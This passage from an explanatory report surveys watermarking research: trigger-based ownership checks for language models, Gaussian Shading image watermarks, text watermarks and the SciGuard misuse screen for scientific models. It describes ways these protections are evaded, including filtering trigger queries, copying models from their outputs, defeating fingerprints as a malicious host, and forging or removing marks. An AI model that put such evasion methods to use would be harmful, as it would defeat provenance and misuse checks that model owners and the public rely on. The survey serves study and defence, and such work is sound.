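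4. The detector reads the bits back out of the passage, finds that they match the prompt, and switches to the forensic state.
5. A writes its reply, but the interface nudges its choice of words to spell out a hidden copyright message. The nudges depend on this trigger's tag, so an old reply will not fit a new trigger.
6. The chatbot shows the reply to the owner, who extracts the message. If it is there, "B" is A.

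If a chatbot claims to run on A, a missing message suggests that the claim is false.

This shows only that a query passed through the owner's interface. The owner could learn much the same by sending the chatbot a unique sentence and checking its own records to see which customer's account the sentence came from. The branch is more useful for convincing a third party, because a trusted examiner with the key can run the test without relying on the owner's records.

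### Stolen weights and filtered queries

If a thief takes the weights and runs them without the branch, a trigger produces an ordinary answer and the method cannot prove ownership. Zhao and colleagues exclude attackers with this kind of access, yet their introduction lists running an unlicensed model among the abuses that motivate the work. The threat is realistic because, according to *iSeal* (2025), thieves often obtain models through leaks or security breaches, and then control both the weights and how the model runs.

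Copies trained on a model's outputs also escape detection. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that if a watermark leaves ordinary answers untouched, a copy trained on them won't pick it up. The 2020 image watermark instead alters every output slightly so that copies will carry the mark. No single scheme can both leave ordinary outputs untouched and mark the copies trained on them. Zhao and colleagues suggest marking a random share of ordinary answers, which would give up some of the quality that their proof protects.

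The reseller could also filter out queries that contain the tag. In the simplest version of the method, the tag is a string of unrelated words, which is easy to spot. The tag is better hidden in the story version, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a detector of machine-written text could still flag it. They argue that any such detector would also flag real customers, and that turning them away would ruin the reseller's business.

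That reply is only partly convincing. As Zhao and colleagues note, a reseller can send suspicious queries to a cheaper model instead of refusing them. A customer flagged by mistake then gets only a somewhat worse answer. The triggers are also conspicuously long, at about 512 words or pieces of words, because each word or piece hides one bit. Changing even one character of the prompt invalidates the tag. Zhao and colleagues argue that rewriting customers' queries would hurt the service, but light rewording may not. They did not test the method against a working filter.

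*BlockDoor* (2024) describes a filter against older triggers in image classifiers. The filter cut successful verification by up to 98% and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than 1%.

### How well other model watermarks survive

No independent test of the branch watermark is known, and tests of related methods are mostly discouraging. Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, studied watermarks that depend on trained-in triggers, like the preliminary check in the passport method. Further training on new data can gradually erase these watermarks. Retraining on the original data, without the triggers, fully restored some of them, provided the weights had not changed too much. An owner could use this only if the suspect's service let customers retrain the model, or if a neutral party did the retraining.

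Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested fingerprints for language models, which are sets of telltale replies that identify a model. Acting as a malicious host, they completely defeated ten recent schemes while keeping the models useful. The schemes' designers had mostly tested them against routine changes such as fine-tuning, not against someone trying to escape detection.

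Reported results are better for newer designs. In *ComMark*'s tests (2025), the watermark still succeeded 72.70% of the time in the worst case of copying a model from its outputs. But the designers ran those tests themselves, and the 2020 image watermark also looked nearly perfect until it was tested on cropped pictures.

Even a watermark that survives may not settle who owns a model. *MeMark* (2026), a watermark for networks that compute with brain-like spikes, passed all 20 of its ownership checks, and none of 30,000 random keys passed. But someone with the weights can search for a key that happens to fit, so the scheme requires owners to commit to their key before they release the model. The group had faced a similar problem in 2021. When a rival added a second watermark over the first, an improved extraction network could still recover the original, but the rival could also recover theirs,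 so deciding between them required a procedure outside the watermark.

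## Watermarks and misuse safeguards for generative AI since 2023

The group's earlier watermarks were meant to identify a model. A company that runs an image generator may also want to recognise the pictures it produces and trace a harmful one to the customer who made it. The group's main method for doing this, Gaussian Shading, grew out of its work on steganography.

### Hiding a message in random choices

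Older steganography hides a message by altering an existing file, and each alteration could reveal that a message is there. Generative models make many random choices when producing an output. An encrypted message looks like random bits, so the sender can use it to determine those choices. Each possible output remains as likely as it would be without a message, so researchers call this method distribution-preserving sampling.

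Kejiang Chen, Weiming Zhang, Yu and colleagues applied the idea to synthetic speech in *Distribution-Preserving Steganography Based on Text-to-Speech Generative Models* (2018), which appeared in a journal in 2021. A common sampling method draws random values until one fits the next part of the message, which can be slow, and speed is still a research topic. *When AI Becomes a "Secret Agent"* (2025), from Hefei University of Technology with Chen as a co-author, describes a trade-off between secrecy, message length and computational efficiency, and presents a scheme for text that aims to improve all three.

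### How Gaussian Shading works

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of such models, does this on a compact array of numbers called the latent representation, which a decoder then turns into a picture. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the array measures 4×64×64, or 16,384 numbers. The starting numbers are normally drawn at random from the standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero.

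Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Shading*, let the watermark choose them instead:

1. The operator gives each customer a 256-bit mark and copies it 64 times, which makes one bit for each of the 16,384 numbers.
2. The operator encrypts these bits with ChaCha20, a stream cipher. It combines them with a long random-looking string computed from a secret key.
3. The encrypted bits determine the starting noise, through the formula below.
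4. The model generates the picture as usual.
5. To read the mark, the operator runs the model backwards to estimate the starting noise, turns each number back into a bit and decrypts the result. The 64 copies of each bit then vote.

The formula in the third step is

$$z = \mathrm{ppf}\left(\frac{u+i}{2^l}\right)$$

Here *l* is the number of bits that each number carries, *i* is the integer those bits represent, and *u* is a new random value between 0 and 1. The function ppf takes a probability and returns the point on the bell curve with that share of the curve below it. In the main version *l* = 1, so *i* is 0 or 1. If *u* = 0.4, a 0 gives ppf(0.2), about −0.84, and a 1 gives ppf(0.7), about 0.52. The bit sets the sign of the number and *u* sets how far it lies from zero. Encrypted bits are 0 and 1 equally often, so (*u* + *i*)/2 is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and *z* follows exactly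 the bell curve the model is designed for.

Running the model backwards is imprecise, especially after someone has compressed or blurred the picture. If each copy of a bit flips independently 30% of the time, the majority of its 64 copies will be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. Across all 256 bits, that averages about one wrong bit in every nine pictures.

### Why the mark is undetectable

Yang and colleagues call a watermark performance-lossless if it meets the standard of the group's provably secure steganography. Every efficient tester *A*, a program that tries to tell marked pictures from ordinary ones, must satisfy

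$$\left|\Pr[A(X^s)=1]-\Pr[A(X)=1]\right| < \mathrm{negl}(\rho)$$

where $X^s$ is a marked picture, $X$ is an ordinary one, and negl(*ρ*) becomes vanishingly small as the key length *ρ* grows. The definition covers image quality too. If the mark made pictures blurrier, a program that measured blur would be a successful tester.

The proof starts by supposing that a tester can tell marked pictures from ordinary ones. Both kinds are made in the same three steps, which turn bits into noise, remove the noise and decode the result. They differ only in the starting bits, which come from ChaCha20 for a marked picture and are truly random for an ordinary one. Someone with a string of unknown origin could run it through the three steps, give the picture to the tester and learn whether the string came from ChaCha20. All three steps are fast, so this would be an efficient attack on the cipher. No such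 attack is known, and if ChaCha20 is secure, the tester cannot exist.

### How well the mark survives

Yang and colleagues also used three versions of Stable Diffusion to test whether the mark survives editing. They applied nine kinds of distortion, including JPEG compression, cropping, blurring and brightness changes, and set the detector to raise a false alarm on one unmarked picture in a million.

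The table gives averages over the nine distortions for Stable Diffusion 2.1, with three older methods for comparison. Tree-Ring puts a fixed pattern into the starting noise, RivaGAN alters the finished image, and Stable Signature retrains the decoder. The last column comes from a statistical test of image quality, where a value above about 2.1 indicates a significant change.

| Watermark | Length in bits | Pictures detected | Bits read correctly | Change in quality |
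|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian Shading | 256 | 99.6% | 97.2% | 0.36 |
| Tree-Ring | Present or absent only | 90.6% | n/a | 2.58 |
| RivaGAN | 32 | 70.6% | 90.2% | 12.29 |
| Stable Signature | 48 | 49.6% | 75.0% | 2.48 |

Part of the lead in detection comes from using a longer mark. An unmarked picture matches about half the bits of any mark by chance. Keeping false alarms to one in a million requires a match of about 65% of the bits in a 256-bit mark, but about 94% in a 32-bit mark. RivaGAN, which uses a 32-bit mark, therefore misses many marked pictures even though it reads 90% of the bits correctly.

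The mark also has to identify the right customer. With a million candidates, Gaussian Shading was almost perfect under seven of the nine distortions, and 95.47% of pictures were matched to the right customer after a change in brightness. Longer marks can be repeated fewer times, and accuracy under distortion fell to 87.7% at 1,024 bits and 73.0% at 4,096 bits.

### A new key for every picture

The 2024 proof covers a tester who sees a single picture, but in practice customers make many. A stream cipher always produces the same string from the same key and nonce (a number that should be new each time). If the operator reuses both, all of a customer's pictures start from noise with the same 16,384 signs. Each picture looks ordinary alone, but the pictures are too similar to one another.

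Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) raised this objection in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* and tested Gaussian Shading with one key throughout. Image quality and variety fell, and a classifier trained on 7,500 watermarked and 7,500 ordinary images learned to recognise the watermark.

The comparison was somewhat unfair, since the group's published code draws a new key and nonce for each picture. In *Towards A Correct Usage of Cryptography in Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, Thietke, Müller and colleagues (2025) measured how much pictures differ from one another. Unmarked pictures and marked pictures with a new nonce each time both scored 0.63, while marked pictures with a reused nonce scored 0.55. They also extended the proof to many pictures, if no nonce repeats. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2024), by an overlapping team,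 adds that fresh keys defeat attacks that look for a pattern shared by many pictures. Both papers fault the original paper for not making the requirement clear.

To meet the requirement, the operator has to store a nonce for every picture it has ever generated and try all of them whenever it checks a picture. Each attempt also increases the chance that an unmarked picture will match by accident, so a large service would have to require a closer match.

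Gunn and colleagues avoid the problem with a pseudorandom code, which Christ and Gunn introduced in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024). The key is a secret list of checks, each requiring the bits at a few positions in the string to add up to an even number. A random string passes about half the checks, while a marked string passes noticeably more, even after some of its bits have changed. Every marked string contains fresh randomness, so the same key can be used for all pictures.

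In theory, nobody without the key can tell marked strings from random ones, but Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that their settings don't meet the theory's conditions, and they advise against using the scheme where undetectability is critical. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, later put the image scheme's security below 46 bits, compared with the usual target of 128 bits. This means that an attack needs fewer than 2⁴⁶ operations.

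### Gaussian Shading++

*Gaussian Shading++* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two designs. Half of the starting noise carries a random 32-bit seed, protected by a pseudorandom code. The other half carries 32 copies of the customer's 256-bit mark, encrypted with a string that depends on the seed and a fixed secret key. The detector recovers the seed first and uses it to decrypt the mark, so the operator no longer needs a record of every picture.

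They also replaced the simple vote with soft decoding, which weights each recovered value by how reliable it is likely to be. In the original, a value of 0.1 counts as much as a value of 2, although a small error could easily have changed the sign of the 0.1. Under the new formula, the 2 counts about 17 times as much. Soft decoding raised the share of bits read correctly on blurred pictures from 94.8% to 97.2%, but it made almost no difference under several other distortions.

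The table shows the share of watermarked images each method detected, again at a false-positive rate of one in a million. The original used a single key here, which makes it look more robust than any version an operator could safely run without storing nonces.

| Distortion | Gaussian Shading, one key | Gunn and colleagues | Gaussian Shading++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 100% | 95.0% | 97.4% |
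| Blurring | 100% | 84.6% | 97.4% |
| Added noise | 100% | 87.8% | 91.8% |

Gaussian Shading++ has a larger advantage over Gunn and colleagues' method when customers change the guidance scale, which controls how closely a picture follows its prompt. The detector is not given this setting. At a high guidance scale of 15, Gaussian Shading++ detected the watermark in 78.2% of blurred pictures, compared with 43.4% for Gunn and colleagues' method.

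The seed is the weak point because if the detector gets it wrong, the whole watermark decrypts into nonsense, however many copies have survived. Some neural compression programs cause this failure by damaging the seed, but the original Gaussian Shading withstands them.

The seed is also much shorter than the proof assumes. In the proof, its length grows with the desired level of security, but the actual seed has 32 bits, which allow only about 4.3 billion values. Among a million pictures, about 116 pairs would share a seed by chance. Two such pictures from the same customer would have the same signs in half of their starting noise. This is unlikely to affect quality, but the guarantee does not strictly hold for a service that generates that many pictures. A longer seed would fix this, though it would probably be harder to recover from a damaged picture.

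### Forged marks and public checking

Watermarks can be forged as well as removed. Yang and colleagues warned in 2024 that an attacker could frame an innocent customer by transferring their watermark to a harmful picture. They assumed that operators could limit the risk by keeping their models secret, but later work showed that attackers can forge a watermark using a substitute model.

Gaussian Shading++ uses a digital signature against forgery, which only the operator can make but anyone can check. The watermark's 256 bits hold 32 bits of customer information and a 224-bit signature. Yang and colleagues tested forgeries made with five substitute models. When the substitute was nearly identical to the operator's model, the signature reduced the forgeries' success rate only from about 94% to 84%. With two older versions of Stable Diffusion, the rate fell from about 89% to 48% for one and 36%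 for the other. Forgeries made with Stable Diffusion XL, which has a substantially different design, failed with or without a signature.

A signature is valid only if every bit is correct, so ordinary editing does more damage. The table shows how often a third party could trace a picture to its maker.

| Distortion | Without signature | With signature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.4% |
| JPEG compression | 97.2% | 72.2% |
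| Added noise | 92.2% | 71.4% |
| Median filter (a form of smoothing) | 96.4% | 35.8% |
| Blurring | 97.6% | 15.8% |

The signature is also short. It uses ECDSA, which produces two numbers that are each about as long as the key, so 224 bits leave room for a key of roughly 112 bits, while 256-bit keys are common. A signature made with a 256-bit key would be twice as long as the whole mark, leaving fewer copies of each bit for correcting errors.

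Public checking also gives up undetectability, because anyone who can verify the mark can find it. In *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, Lee and Chang (2026) point out that even an undetectable mark can be easier to remove deliberately than its resistance to random damage would suggest, and they count Gaussian Shading++ among the schemes with this weakness. They prove that a deliberate attack on their own design does no better than random noise about 1.4 times as strong, even if the attacker can query a detector many times.

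Such detectors are becoming common. According to Lee and Chang, Google already lets the public check for SynthID, the watermark in content from its Gemini models, and Anthropic has announced a detection service for its text watermarks. They link the trend partly to the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require a label in a file's metadata and encourage adding watermarks. Evidence that companies use the group's method is much weaker. Lee and Chang mention practical deployments of Gaussian Shading but name no company or product.

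### Marking text without access to the model

Most text watermarks influence a language model's choice of words as it generates text. A business that builds on another company's model usually cannot do this, since it receives only the finished text. Xi Yang, Kejiang Chen, Weiming Zhang, Yu and colleagues designed a watermark for this situation in *Watermarking Text Generated by Black-Box Language Models* (2023).

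Their method assigns each word a random-looking bit. In ordinary text, about half the words have a 1. The program replaces some of the words that have a 0 with synonyms that fit the context and have a 1, and a detector later counts the 1s. If the detector checks 200 words, fewer than one ordinary text in 50,000 would have 130 or more 1s by chance.

Unlike Gaussian Shading, this watermark changes what the reader sees, so it cannot be performance-lossless. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* that rewriting finished text adds delay and shifts its meaning. They also warn that false alarms can outnumber correct detections when few documents are watermarked, as happens with deepfake detectors. A designer can reduce false alarms by requiring a stronger match, but this misses short or heavily edited texts.

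### Screening requests to scientific models

A watermark can help trace harmful content but does not stop a model from producing it. *Control Risk for Potential Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2023), by Jiyan He, Yu and colleagues from USTC and Microsoft, is about preventing misuse, mainly in chemistry, where a model that helps design or make a medicine might also help someone make a poison.

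The safeguard, SciGuard, is a program built on a language model. It receives users' requests to scientific models and assesses the risk of each one before deciding whether to help. He and colleagues also assembled a set of harmful requests, SciMT-Safety, to compare SciGuard with other AI systems. SciGuard gave the least harmful responses and still performed well on harmless tasks. However, it can protect only models that users have to reach through it, so anyone who downloads an open scientific model can run that model without the safeguard.
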